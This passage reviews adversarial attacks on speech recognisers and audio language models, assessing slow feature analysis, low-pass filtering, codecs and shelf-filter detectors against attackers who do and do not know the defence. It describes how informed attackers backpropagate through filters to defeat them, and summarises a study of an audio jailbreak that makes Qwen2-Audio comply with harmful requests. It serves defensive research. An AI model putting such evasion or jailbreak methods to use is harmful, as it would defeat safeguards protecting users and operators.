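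With the filters on, every W for attacked recordings is 15, so the protection is consistent across random starts. On clean recordings, W is 15 for every version that uses SFA. For the low-pass version it is exactly 27.5, the value expected from two identical systems.

Switching the filter off raises the low-pass version's error on clean audio to 1.07%, with a W of 16.5, just inside the limit. The likely cause is a mismatch between training and use, since the network was trained on audio with nearly empty top frequency bands. With the filter on, there is no mismatch, and the frequencies it removes evidently contribute little to telling digits apart.

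The test found no significant loss, but a small loss is still possible. The low-pass version and the baseline differ by 0.01 points, but with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14 over five runs each, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.2 points either way. A real increase of about a quarter in the baseline's small error rate could have gone undetected. The test also covers only the variation due to random starting weights, not the effect of other speakers, noisier rooms or a larger vocabulary.

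Testing on a larger vocabulary is especially important for the low-pass filter, because English has many pairs such as "sin" and "thin" that differ only in a consonant with much of its energy at high frequencies. The eleven digit names in TIDIGITS include no such pair, so the dataset is a lenient test of how much a low-pass filter reduces recognition accuracy.

### "More than four times more robust"

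The abstract describes the final proposed model as similar to the baseline on clean data and more than four times more robust. That figure is for the version with only the low-pass filter (44.32 / 10.46 = 4.2). By the same calculation, combining the filter with slow feature analysis would be 9 times more robust, but with 2.8 times the error on clean data.

The headline result therefore does not use SFA, the method in the paper's title. Alone, SFA is a worse choice than the low-pass filter because it gives about the same protection (a WER against the target of 43.50%, compared with 44.32%) with nearly three times the clean error. Its results also vary more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 7 points on attacked recordings. The case for SFA is that adding it to the low-pass filter raises the WER against the target from 44% to 94%.

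The ratio is also a poor measure of robustness. Its denominator is the error left after a successful attack on the undefended system, so a better attack makes the same defence look stronger. If the attacks on the baseline had missed only 2% of the target words and nothing else had changed, the low-pass version would have counted as 22 times more robust. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached every target exactly, which would make the ratio infinite. The baseline error of over 10% suggests that the optimiser in the 2021 experiment could have been improved.

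The share of the target that the attacker still obtains is more informative. Because insertions can only add to the WER, a WER of 44.32% means the recogniser got at least 55.7% of the target digits right, compared with at least 89.5% without a defence. An attacker who needs only one digit, for instance to pick an option in a telephone menu, would probably still succeed about half of the time against the low-pass version.

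Pizarro and colleagues write that the success rate of attacks fell, but their tables give the mean WER rather than the share of attacks that produced the complete target. A rough estimate of that share assumes that each digit succeeds or fails independently and that all target lengths from one to five digits are equally common. About 73% of attacks on the baseline would then produce the complete target, compared with 24% for the low-pass version and 1% for the combination. Errors in speech recognition tend to cluster, which would make complete successes more common at the same WER, while insertions would make them rarer.

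The word error rate (WER) against the attacker's target and the share of attacks that produce the exact target can differ a good deal as measures of robustness. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, reported both for recognisers trained with and without added noise, reverberation and speed changes. For one of the four architectures tested, training with these additions raised the WER against the target from 5.5% to 14.9%. That is a 2.7-fold gain in robustness by the measure used in the 2021 experiment, but the share of attacks that produced the exact target fell only from 88% to 74%.

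### Whether the speaker's words come back

In the 2021 paper's "five seven" example, the recogniser output "five five" after either SFA or low-pass filtering, so neither transform restored the speaker's words.

One example cannot show how often this happens, and neither can the tables, which score attacked recordings only against the target text. Earlier work gives some reason to expect poor transcripts. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) ran the same kind of attack on a nearly identical digit recogniser and on three alternatives designed to estimate their own uncertainty. The alternatives resisted the target text better than the standard network, but accuracy on the speaker's actual words fell equally in all four. They concluded that the original text is difficult to recover under attack.

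Their systems had no filter, so the finding applies only loosely here. It does show that a system can avoid producing the attacker's target phrase without recovering what was actually said. That may be acceptable for a voice-controlled lock, which can stay shut when transcription fails, but someone relying on captions would still be reading the wrong words.

### How large the perturbations were

The attacks in both tables used a perturbation bound of ε = 0.5, but Pizarro and colleagues do not state its units or the type of norm. If samples run from −1 to 1 and ε limits the largest change to any one sample, a value of 0.5 would allow a perturbation louder than most speech. Däubener and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.02 for their main tests. Gradient descent may have stopped well below 0.5, but the 2021 paper reports neither dBx nor the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, so we cannot compare these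 perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB or tell whether a listener would have noticed them.

With ε = 0.5, the attacker could make the target text much harder to disrupt than the quietest possible perturbation would, and the filters still disrupted it, so the generous bound is not necessarily a flaw in the test. However, the attacker's objective did not reward perturbations for surviving a filter, so the attack may not have used the extra room.

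Pizarro and colleagues also tried smaller perturbation bounds (ε), from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, with 1,000 new attacks for each network at each step. With SFA and the low-pass filter combined, the WER against the target stayed above 80% over this whole range. At the lower end, a high WER is little evidence that the defence works, because when ε is 0 there is no perturbation and the recogniser simply transcribes the speaker, whose words are unrelated to the randomly chosen target.

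To estimate the WER of such a transcript, suppose that the spoken string and the target each have one to five digits, with all lengths equally likely. The longer of the two then averages 3.8 digits, and the target averages 3. If no digits matched, every digit of the longer string would count as an error, and the WER would be 3.8/3, or 127%. Chance matches lower this somewhat, but it probably stays above 100%. An undefended recogniser would therefore also score "above 80%" without any attack.

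Däubener and colleagues varied ε over the same range, with 100 attacks at each value, and found that accuracy on the target text rose until about 0.04 and then levelled off. A high WER at 0.01 or 0.02 thus partly reflects an attack that has not yet reached full strength. Their results suggest that comparisons between the defended and undefended systems become informative at about 0.04.

By the same estimate, the 94% that the combination scored at ε = 0.5 is slightly below what one would expect if the attack had no influence. The recogniser may still have output a few target digits, or it may have output fewer digits than the speaker said, which would bring the score nearer to 100%.

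### Why the filters disrupted the attacks

Pizarro and colleagues conclude that removing high frequencies and relying on the slowest features limits the space in which an attacker can add noise effectively. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that the attacker computed a precise pattern for one version of the input and it no longer matched the slightly different version the recogniser received.

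A fixed filter multiplies each frequency by a constant, so after the logarithm it adds a nearly constant amount to each band. This shifts the 13 cepstral coefficients by a fixed offset and hardly changes their first and second derivatives, which make up the other 26 inputs to the network. The approximation fails in bands that the filter almost empties. The offset affected recognition of clean speech quite little, and the network trained only on SFA output had a clean WER of 2.28% with SFA on and 2.71% with it off. The attacks were far more sensitive, and switching SFA on raised their WER against the target from 12.66% to 43.50%.

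If this explanation is right, the defence does not depend much on removing fast changes. Turning up the bass might work nearly as well if the network were trained on audio altered in the same way. The experiment had no such control, such as a filter that alters low frequencies or a small amount of random noise. It also did not test the baseline network with a filter added only at test time, which would have separated the effect of the filter from that of retraining.

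Däubener and colleagues provide indirect evidence that attacks on this recogniser are easy to disturb. They replaced its single network with several networks, or with one whose weights or units vary at random, and did no filtering. At the higher values of ε, the attacks then achieved only 40% to 70% accuracy on the target text, which is a WER of 30% to 60%. Each 2021 transform used alone gives a WER in the same range. An average of five ordinary networks also transcribed 99.4% of words in clean speech correctly, against 99.1% for the standard network.

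A different explanation could apply to the low-pass version. Its network was never trained on loud sound above 7.5 kHz, so it may respond to such sound erratically. An attacker unaware of the filter could end up exploiting those frequencies, which the filter then removes. Part of the 44% would then reflect how badly this particular attacker was misdirected.

The mixed version was trained on original recordings as well as SFA output, so unprocessed audio was familiar input. Its WER against the target still rose to 48% with SFA on. This partial check suggests that unfamiliar input is not necessary to explain the effect of SFA. The experiment had no mixed version for the low-pass filter.

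The hardest result to explain is that adding a low-pass filter to SFA more than doubled the WER against the target. If SFA works mostly as an average of two neighbouring samples, it already cuts a 7 kHz tone to a fifth of its amplitude and higher tones by more, which would seem to leave the filter little to remove. Small absolute changes may still matter because of the logarithm. The filter can still reduce a band that SFA has cut to a tenth by another factor of a hundred, and the cosine transform spreads that change over all 13 coefficients. Together, the offsets from SFA and the filter might then push the attacker's pattern much further from its intended place than either does alone.

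SFA may also have done more than take an average. A network can usually learn to compensate for a fixed average, so the tripling of the clean error is more than one would expect from averaging alone. A contribution from the quadratic terms, or weights that changed from one recording to the next, could explain both observations. Without the learned weights one cannot tell which happened, and Pizarro and colleagues do not say which transform came first.

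The explanations lead to different predictions about an informed attacker, who includes the filters in the computation. Such an attacker should still struggle if the filters shrink the usable space, but should lose very little if they only shift the features, because the attack can allow for the shift from the start. An experiment with unaware attackers cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Later tests

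Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks and large-vocabulary recognisers to future work. They expected training time to become a problem on larger tasks, because they had to train every version in their experiment from scratch. They suggested reusing the lower layers of a pretrained network.

As of December 2026, no published paper or thesis appears to test SFA as a speech defence in either setting, or to independently replicate the 2021 result. Ruhr University Bochum's list of Pizarro's publications runs to 2026, and the later entries concern attack detection, training with added noise, and synthetic speech.

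Two of these papers come close to the missing experiments. Pizzi and colleagues attacked four architectures trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, but the defence they examined was noise-augmented training. All 300 attacks on their undefended transformer produced the exact target sentence, with perturbations averaging −56 dB relative to the speech, which shows how far the digit experiment is from current conditions. In *DistriBlock*, Pizarro and colleagues applied a 7 kHz low-pass filter to large-vocabulary recognisers, but they used it to help detect attacks and did not try SFA.

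In *DistriBlock*, the 2021 researchers later listed low-pass filtering and SFA among several changes to the input that become less effective once an attacker builds them into the optimisation. They cited 2019 work by Yang and colleagues, which predates the SFA experiment, so for SFA the claim is inferred from other transformations rather than measured. The inference is reasonable because every step of SFA is ordinary arithmetic on the waveform, and an attacker can compute gradients through it.

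Other researchers have since tested the low-pass filtering part of the defence at least once, though against a different type of attack. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* studies an attack that places a short sound before a recording to make Whisper's tiny English model output nothing. Low-pass filtering weakened this attack most with a cut-off between 6.5 and 7 kHz. The attacker was again unaware of the filter, and most of the results came from single runs.

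## Other filter tests with unaware attackers, and where perturbation energy lies

Pizarro and colleagues chose their filters on the premise that perturbations often lie at high frequencies. If they do, low-pass filtering should also protect other recognisers, and tests on other systems give mixed support for this. The filtering should also work by removing much of the perturbation, but measurements of perturbations give little support for that.

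### Filter and codec tests from 2018 to 2022

One of the earliest and most favourable results comes from a course project at the University of Colorado, Colorado Springs, in which Lemmond and Fitzgibbons (2018) tried to undo Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech with compression, noise reduction, frequency shifting and low-pass filtering. Low-pass filtering worked best. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018) report in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* that it recovered the original label for 90.11% of the attacked recordings but noticeably reduced general accuracy. Their summary gives neither the cut-off nor the size of the reduction. A low cut-off could explain the loss, since it would also remove part of the speech.

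Rajaratnam and colleagues tested a much simpler system, a small neural network that assigns a one-second recording to one of ten words. Their attacker used a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients and instead repeatedly varies the noise, keeping the versions that bring the network closer to the target word. They made 1,800 attacked recordings, 20 for each of the 90 possible pairs of spoken word and target word, and added 1,800 clean recordings.

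The defence ran the classifier twice, on the raw audio and on a processed copy, and flagged the recording as an attack if the two answers differed. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that were attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the method flagged. The last column, calculated from the other two, is how often the processing changed the answer on clean speech.

| Processing | Precision | Recall | Clean recordings flagged |
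|---|---|---|---|
| Band-pass filter | 97.3% | 40.6% | 1.1% |
| MP3 compression | 93.7% | 70.7% | 4.8% |
| AAC compression | 95.0% | 81.2% | 4.3% |
| Opus speech codec | 94.5% | 81.8% | 4.8% |
| Stereo panning and 1% lengthening | 95.8% | 82.4% | 3.6% |
| Speex speech codec | 93.7% | 88.5% | 6.0% |

The band-pass filter disturbed clean speech least, but it left the classifier's answer unchanged for nearly 60% of the attacks. Panning and lengthening, which changes the volume of the stereo channels and stretches the recording slightly, caught twice as many attacks as the filter did. This method does not remove any range of frequencies, so an attack can fail without losing its high-frequency part.

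Rajaratnam and colleagues raised recall to 91.2%, with a precision of 93.5%, by combining the six methods and flagging every recording on which at least two changed the answer. In the attacks that this vote missed, the perturbation had raised the recording's mean frequency by an average of 988 Hz, compared with 1,176 Hz in the attacks it detected. They concluded that the missed perturbations were lower in frequency, within the range of speech, where a filter cannot remove them without damaging the words.

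That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 188 Hz gap is statistically significant but only about a third of the standard deviation within either group, so the two groups overlap heavily. A quieter perturbation at the same frequencies would also raise the mean less.

A follow-up, *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (Rajaratnam, 2018), added random noise to chosen frequency bands instead of removing them. A combination of five bands detected attacks on the same kind of classifier with 91.8% precision and 93.5% recall. Adding noise thus disrupted these attacks about as well as the whole set of six earlier methods.

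Codecs did even better against Carlini and Wagner's attack. In *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Cloud-aided Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2019) made 4,070 attacked recordings for DeepSpeech, all with the same 64-character target, and compared the transcripts before and after compression. They count clean audio as the positive class, so their "false negatives" are clean recordings wrongly flagged as attacks. With the telephone codec G.729, this test flagged 4.6% of clean recordings and missed only 0.02% of attacks, or about one in the whole set. MP3 at 128 kilobits per second performed almost identically, with 5.1% of clean recordings flagged. G.729 carries nothing above 4 kHz, whereas MP3 at that rate keeps far more of the spectrum, so the loss of high frequencies is unlikely to have broken these attacks.

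The least favourable early test comes from a study that reverses the usual roles. In *aaeCAPTCHA*, Hossen and Hei (2022) proposed perturbing the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, so that a bot's speech recogniser would fail. The bot's owner then has a reason to filter the audio. Hossen and Hei perturbed 500 audiobook recordings to make DeepSpeech produce any wrong transcript, rather than a particular one, which raised the WER against the true text from 6.6% to 111.9%.

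Low-pass filtering hardly helped. The WER was 107.3% with a cut-off at 6 kHz and 105.5% at 4 kHz. It was lowest, at 85.9%, with a cut-off at 1.5 kHz, which also removes much of what distinguishes consonants. Band-pass filters, downsampling and four codecs all left the WER above 88%. Only one treatment, a band-pass setting, produced any perfect transcript, and it produced one in 500. Hossen and Hei do not report how the filters affected clean recordings, so part of the remaining error may come from the filters themselves.

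### How much of a perturbation lies at high frequencies

Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, plotted the average spectrum of one sentence before and after Carlini and Wagner's attack. The perturbation stood out at high frequencies mainly because speech has so little energy there. This helps to explain why researchers associate perturbations with high frequencies, although a perturbation that is conspicuous at 7 kHz may have most of its energy at other frequencies.

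They also trained networks to tell attacked recordings from clean ones. Standard mel features, which have narrow bands at low frequencies, gave an area under the detection curve (AUC) of 0.941, where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Reversing the scale, so that the narrow bands were at high frequencies, raised the AUC to 0.980. The advantage was much larger when the test attack was of a kind not used in training. A detector trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack and tested on the genetic attack had an AUC of 0.946 with the reversed scale, compared with 0.576 with the standard one. High frequencies are therefore useful for detecting attacks, but these results do not show that the attacks depend on them.

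A related study of systems that identify speakers by voice, *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022), models the perturbation as white noise, which has equal energy at every frequency. In 16 kHz audio, an ideal low-pass filter with a 7 kHz cut-off would remove one eighth of such a perturbation's energy. This would make it only 0.6 dB quieter, which few listeners would notice.

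Other attacks put even less energy at high frequencies. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that about 12% of perturbation energy lay above 4 kHz for both speech and music. White noise would have 50% of its energy there. These perturbations had to survive compression, which probably pushed them towards lower frequencies, so the figure may be lower than is typical for attacks.

An attacker can also avoid high frequencies. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes perturbations against DeepSpeech that stay between 1 and 4 kHz, a band chosen because it gave less distortion. They were designed to survive playback through a loudspeaker, but they would also pass through a 7 kHz low-pass filter intact. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that when the available band is narrower, an informed attacker puts more of the perturbation inside it.

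*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) is the most direct test of which frequencies an attack depends on. Chen, Kim and colleagues studied a jailbreak, an attack that makes a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, on Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model whose first stage comes from Whisper. Adding a perturbation raised the success rate on 520 spoken requests from 0.8% to 76.7%. They then deleted frequency bands from the perturbation alone, so damage to the speech could not affect the result.

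Deleting the top band, roughly 5.6 to 8 kHz, cut the attack's success rate to 5.4%. This supports low-pass filtering less strongly than it might seem, because the band covers more than a quarter of the frequency range and deleting other bands also broke the attack. The more energy a band contained, the more its removal lowered the success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When Chen and colleagues redrew the bands to have equal width or equal energy, deleting any one of them could sharply reduce success.

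When the frequency range was divided into 16 bands with equal perturbation energy, removing only the band from 7,520 to 7,960 Hz reduced the attack success rate to 10%. That band holds one sixteenth of the energy in about one eighteenth of the frequency range, so the perturbation's energy is about as dense there as white noise's would be. The experiment had no matching control at this resolution, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether this band is special.

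By contrast, the success rate stayed near its original level when the whole perturbation was made quieter, even though this removed as much energy as deleting a band would. The attack evidently depends on the relative strengths of its components, and it can lose some energy as long as these stay the same. This favours the explanation that filters disturb a precise pattern over the explanation that they remove the part of the perturbation that makes the attack succeed.

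A small pilot with 20 requests supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues recomputed the attack using only a random half of the points in time and frequency, and it succeeded 86% of the time on average. Attacks confined to one or two of the tested bands had success rates of only 0% to 40%. An attack can therefore succeed without many of the components it would normally use, if the attacker knows from the start which ones are unavailable and enough of the spectrum remains.

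### Tests on Whisper and audio language models

In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Wong and Shen ran the only recent test of a plain low-pass filter on Whisper, using it against their 0.64-second muting sound. They filtered the audio with a Butterworth filter, a common design with a smooth passband, and did not retrain the model. The WER figures are measured against the true text.

| Cut-off | Attacked: empty transcripts | Attacked: WER | Clean: WER |
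|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 56.9% |
| 7.5 kHz | 99.5% | 99.7% | 56.4% |
| 7.25 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.5% |
| 7 kHz | 35% | 79.5% | 56.2% |
| 6.5 kHz | 37% | 71.7% | 57.0% |
| 6 kHz | 55.5% | 79.0% | 56.9% |
| 5 kHz | 55% | 78.6% | 56.3% |

At 7 kHz, the filter stopped about two thirds of the attacks from muting the model completely, but the WER was still 79.5%, so many of the resulting transcripts were poor. The filter made almost no measurable difference to WER on clean speech. However, the baseline WER was 57%, compared with around 36% for the same model in the paper's other experiments. This difference is unexplained, and a small loss from filtering could be hard to detect against such a high baseline.

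The attack muted the model 20 percentage points more often with a cut-off at 5 kHz than at 7 kHz. If the filter worked only by removing high-frequency energy, the lower cut-off should have been at least as effective. The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of test recordings, but all the figures come from one attack sound, and another might be most vulnerable at a different cut-off.

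Compression also gives mixed results on current recognisers. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) attacked the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 on 1,000 audiobook recordings. The attacker wanted any wrong transcript, did not know about the compression, and could change each sample by at most a thousandth of the speech's peak (−60 dB). Random noise of that size had no effect on either recogniser.

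They compared MP3 and Opus with three neural codecs, which use a trained network to encode the sound as entries from learned tables and then rebuild the sound from those entries. The codecs ran at very low data rates, 8 kilobits per second for MP3 and about 4.5 for the others. All figures are WER against the true text.

| Condition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no codec | 5.3% | 3.9% |
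| Attacked, no codec | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attacked, MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attacked, Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attacked, EnCodec (neural) | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Attacked, DAC (neural) | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Attacked, Mimi (neural) | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's errors but left wav2vec 2.0 with more errors than it made with no defence. The attack had harmed wav2vec 2.0 less, so compression had less damage to undo, and it also degraded the speech. After MP3 or Opus, both recognisers had a WER between 17% and 20%, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from the codec. The neural codecs preserved the speech better and helped both recognisers.

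Researchers have tested simple processing as a defence for audio language models mostly as a side question. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed a four-second noise that made Qwen2-Audio output exactly "Hey Qwen". They had trained the noise to tolerate shifts in time, added noise and randomly missing frequency bands, but not the defences they then tried. The attack still succeeded 70% of the time against full-strength noise reduction, which suppresses weak frequencies, and 100% of the time at every milder setting. EnCodec compression stopped the attack completely at data rates up to 12 kilobits per second, and half of the time at 24.

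They also changed the sample rate. The attack survived at 0.8 and 1.2 times the original rate and failed at 0.6 and 1.4 times. Lowering the rate removes the highest frequencies, as a low-pass filter does, but raising it removes nothing, so the failure at 1.4 times suggests that the change also altered the speed and pitch of the sound. When they played the noise through a laptop and recorded it on a phone, the attack still worked without a defence, but any change of sample rate, EnCodec at any setting, or noise reduction at full strength defeated it. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how these defences affect ordinary speech.

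A third type of attack keeps a model generating output until it reaches its length limit, which wastes computing time. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) achieved this in 84% to 87% of cases on two audio language models, with perturbations of at most one ten-thousandth of full amplitude. They found that MP3 compression weakens the attack and expect filtering and resampling to do the same, though they measured neither.

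### Why the same filter helps in one test and not in another

The attacker's goal explains much of the disagreement. A filter can stop a targeted attack just by disrupting the target text, but when any wrong transcript will do, it has to restore the speaker's words, which is far harder. The perturbations in the CAPTCHA and jailbreak studies had nearly the same maximum amplitude, about 1% of full scale. Low-pass filters barely affected the CAPTCHA, which only had to cause mistakes, while removing a narrow frequency band stopped the jailbreak, which had to produce one specific kind of response.

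Targeted attacks are easier to disrupt when the target is longer. If processing the audio had an independent 1% chance of changing each character, it would alter a 64-character target 47% of the time. A classifier that chooses among ten words makes a single decision, which changes only if another word scores higher than the target. This may be why the band-pass filter did so little to the one-word attacks of 2018, while mild MP3 compression changed nearly every long target on DeepSpeech. Attacks also differ in how much margin they leave for distortion. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the quietest perturbation that works, whereas the "Hey Qwen" noise was trained to withstand several kinds of distortion.

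The effect of the cut-off is less predictable. A lower cut-off always removes more of the perturbation, but it also removes more speech, and on Whisper it did not give better protection.

Finally, the loss of accuracy on clean speech depends on the recogniser's training data. Pizarro and colleagues retrained their network on filtered audio and found almost no loss from the low-pass filter, whereas Lemmond and Fitzgibbons reported a noticeable loss on DeepSpeech. Whisper did not need retraining, probably because its training data was so varied. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026) show in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* how sensitive a network can be to filtering it was not trained on. They raised or lowered each frequency band by a constant factor, chosen separately for each recording to cause a mistake, and this alone sharply reduced the accuracy of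 two networks, including on a set of 35 spoken words. Training one of the networks on such filters made it much more robust, but slightly reduced its clean accuracy and took up to ten times as long. A fixed 7 kHz cut-off is much milder than these worst-case filters, but the result supports retraining a recogniser before putting a filter in front of it.

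## Experiments in which the attacker knows the filter

Retraining can recover most of the accuracy lost by applying a mild filter to clean speech. The filter's value then depends on how well it works against attackers who know about it. The few experiments with such attackers cover smoothing, downsampling, simple filters and codecs, but not slow feature analysis (SFA), so any argument for or against SFA has to rest on its mathematics.

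### The filter and the recogniser as one system

An attacker who knows the filter g can treat the deployed system f(g(x)) as a recogniser with one extra step. The attacker computes the gradient needed for the attack by using the chain rule to backpropagate the gradient of the recogniser f through g.

For a linear filter, carrying the gradient back means filtering it. If a matrix G stands for the filter, and z = G(x + δ) is what the recogniser receives, then

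gradient with respect to δ = Gᵀ · (gradient with respect to z).

The transpose Gᵀ is the same filter run backwards in time, with the same gain as G at each frequency. If the filter removes everything above 7 kHz, the gradient also contains nothing above 7 kHz, so a plain gradient step puts no perturbation there and the attacker does not have to work out which frequencies get through.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that when a preprocessor is smooth, gradients through the combined system are often enough to defeat it. The paper mainly studies defences without a usable gradient, for instance because they round values or make random choices. If such a preprocessor changes its input only a little, the attacker can run it normally but treat it as changing nothing when computing the gradient. Each step is then slightly wrong, but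 over many steps the errors matter little. The paper examines nine defences for image classifiers, all accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and said to resist white-box attackers. Seven depended on missing or misleading gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

A fixed filter offers little lasting protection because attackers can build a copy and test attacks on it for as long as they like. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. Choosing the filter at random for each recording changes the problem, because the attacker doesn't know which filter will be used.

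Keeping the cut-off secret would not help much, because a perturbation confined to low frequencies passes through any low-pass filter whose cut-off is above those frequencies. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) describes perturbations restricted to the low frequencies that dominate the original data. Its tests included single-word speech classifiers, each trained on audio with a particular low-pass cut-off. These perturbations survived the filtering much better than ordinary ones, even though they were not recomputed for any of the filters.

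### Smoothing and downsampling on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner had already built attacks on DeepSpeech that survived added noise and MP3 compression. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018, presented at a conference in 2019), Yang, Li and colleagues tested other transforms on the same recogniser, against an attacker who knew which transform was used. They wanted to know whether simple transforms borrowed from image defences also protect speech recognition. Downsampling reduces the sampling rate from 16 to 8 kHz and then restores it, which removes frequencies above 4 kHz. Smoothing replaces each sample with the median or average of a seven-sample window centred on it. Quantisation rounds each sample to a multiple of a fixed step. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds the audio.

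The transforms appeared very effective on simple tasks when the attacker did not know about them. A genetic attack on a single-word classifier succeeded 84% of the time with no defence, and at most 3.2% of the time after downsampling, median smoothing or quantisation. Yang and colleagues tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech using 50 recordings from LibriSpeech and 50 from Common Voice. Each pair of figures in the table gives the LibriSpeech result first, then Common Voice. All WER figures are measured against the true text.

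| Transform | Clean: WER | Unaware attack: WER | Informed attack: success | Informed attack: loudness (dBx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% / 27.5% | 102.8% / 95.9% | – | −36.1 / −35.7 (ordinary attack) |
| Downsampling | 11.8% / 31.2% | 41.2% / 69.6% | 92% / 90% | −21.4 / −20.9 |
| Median smoothing | 3.6% / 27.0% | 35.1% / 73.6% | 98% / 96% | −23.6 / −23.4 |
| Average smoothing | not given | not given | not given | −25.6 / −25.1 |
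| Quantisation (step 256) | 3.5% / 42.9% | 29.1% / 70.7% | 98% / 100% | −11.0 / −9.5 |
| Autoencoder | 30.0% / 57.6% | 99.4% / 76.5% | not tested | not tested |

Unlike the 2021 experiment with SFA, this one shows how many of the speaker's own words the recogniser recovers. On LibriSpeech, median smoothing cut the WER of attacked recordings from 103% to 35%, so the recogniser got most of the words right again. On the noisier Common Voice recordings, the WER stayed at about 70% or more with every transform.

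DeepSpeech's language model, which favours likely word sequences, hides some of the damage that median smoothing does to the transcription of clean speech. With the language model, smoothing appears to have almost no effect on accuracy. Without it, smoothing raised the clean WER from 12.4% to 16.4% on LibriSpeech and from 37.7% to 43.4% on Common Voice. Downsampling nearly quadrupled the error on LibriSpeech even with the language model.

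The transforms gave almost no protection once the attacker took them into account. Downsampling worked best, but the attack still succeeded on 46 of the 50 LibriSpeech recordings and 45 of the 50 from Common Voice. With only 50 recordings, the true rate for LibriSpeech could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Yang and colleagues give no success rate for averaging, but they describe all the smoothing transforms as ineffective against an attacker who knows about them.

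The attacks became louder. On LibriSpeech, the perturbation's peak grew by a factor of 3.3 (10.4 dB) against averaging, 4.2 against median smoothing and 5.4 against downsampling. Yang and colleagues consider anything between −45 and −15 dB tolerable to listeners, but they ran no listening test. Against quantisation, the perturbation exceeded that range, with a peak more than a quarter as high as the speech's. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that listeners could ignore the increase.

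Yang and colleagues preferred a detector that compares the transcript of the first half of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript. The two usually agree on clean speech but often differ on attacked speech. The detector reached an AUC of 0.93 or slightly more on both collections. A version that chose the splitting point at random still scored about 0.87 against their own informed attacks, and they concluded that the method was resistant. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) described a better attack that fooled the hardest, fully randomised version of the detector every time, with little extra perturbation. Surviving an informed attack is therefore weaker evidence about a defence than failing one, because a better attack may still be found.

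### WaveGuard's shelf filter

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) tested a filter more directly in *WaveGuard*, though as part of a detector. Like Rajaratnam and colleagues, they transcribed each recording before and after a transform, and flagged it if the two transcripts differed by more than a threshold. To evade detection, the attacker therefore has to make both versions produce the target text, or something very close to it.

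The filter was a pair of shelf filters, which turn down a range of frequencies without removing it. For each recording, the software calculates the spectral centroid of every frame, which is the average frequency weighted by strength, and takes the median. It then turns down frequencies above 1.5 times this median and those below a tenth of it, with a gain setting of −30. If that setting is in decibels, as is usual, about 3% of the amplitude remains. Filtering takes 0.035 seconds per recording on an ordinary processor, compared with 2.5 seconds for one DeepSpeech transcription, so almost all of the extra time comes from transcribing each recording twice.

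Against attackers who didn't know about the filter, it had an AUC of 1.00 for three targeted attacks, including the one that Qin and colleagues designed to survive room reverberation. Its AUC was slightly lower, at 0.92, for a universal perturbation that only had to cause mistakes.

In the informed tests, Hussain and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech on 100 Common Voice recordings. The table gives peak perturbation on the 16-bit scale, where samples run from −32,768 to 32,767. The AUC for unaware attackers comes from tests with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The last column gives the share of attacks that still produced the exact target after the transform.

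| Transform | AUC, unaware | AUC, informed | Peak perturbation | Loudness (dBx) | Exact target after transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81 | −45.3 | 100% (no transform) |
| Shelf filter | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 | −44.1 | 72% |
| Quantisation to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 | −36.7 | 81% |
| Downsampling to 6 kHz | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 | −32.7 | 78% |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | 2,167 | −16.7 | 73% |
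| Rebuilding from a mel spectrum | 1.00 | 0.48 | 2,461 | −15.1 | 31% |

Detection with the shelf filter fell from perfect to slightly worse than chance, while the attacker's perturbation became about 1 dB louder. An AUC below 0.5 means that filtering tended to change the transcripts of clean recordings more than those of attacked ones.

If the same filter stood in front of the recogniser, with no comparison of transcripts, the last column would matter more than the AUC. The transcript after filtering matched the target exactly 72% of the time. Most failures were near misses, since the transcript differed from the target by only 2% of characters on average. An attacker who had to fool the recogniser only on the filtered audio would have had an easier task.

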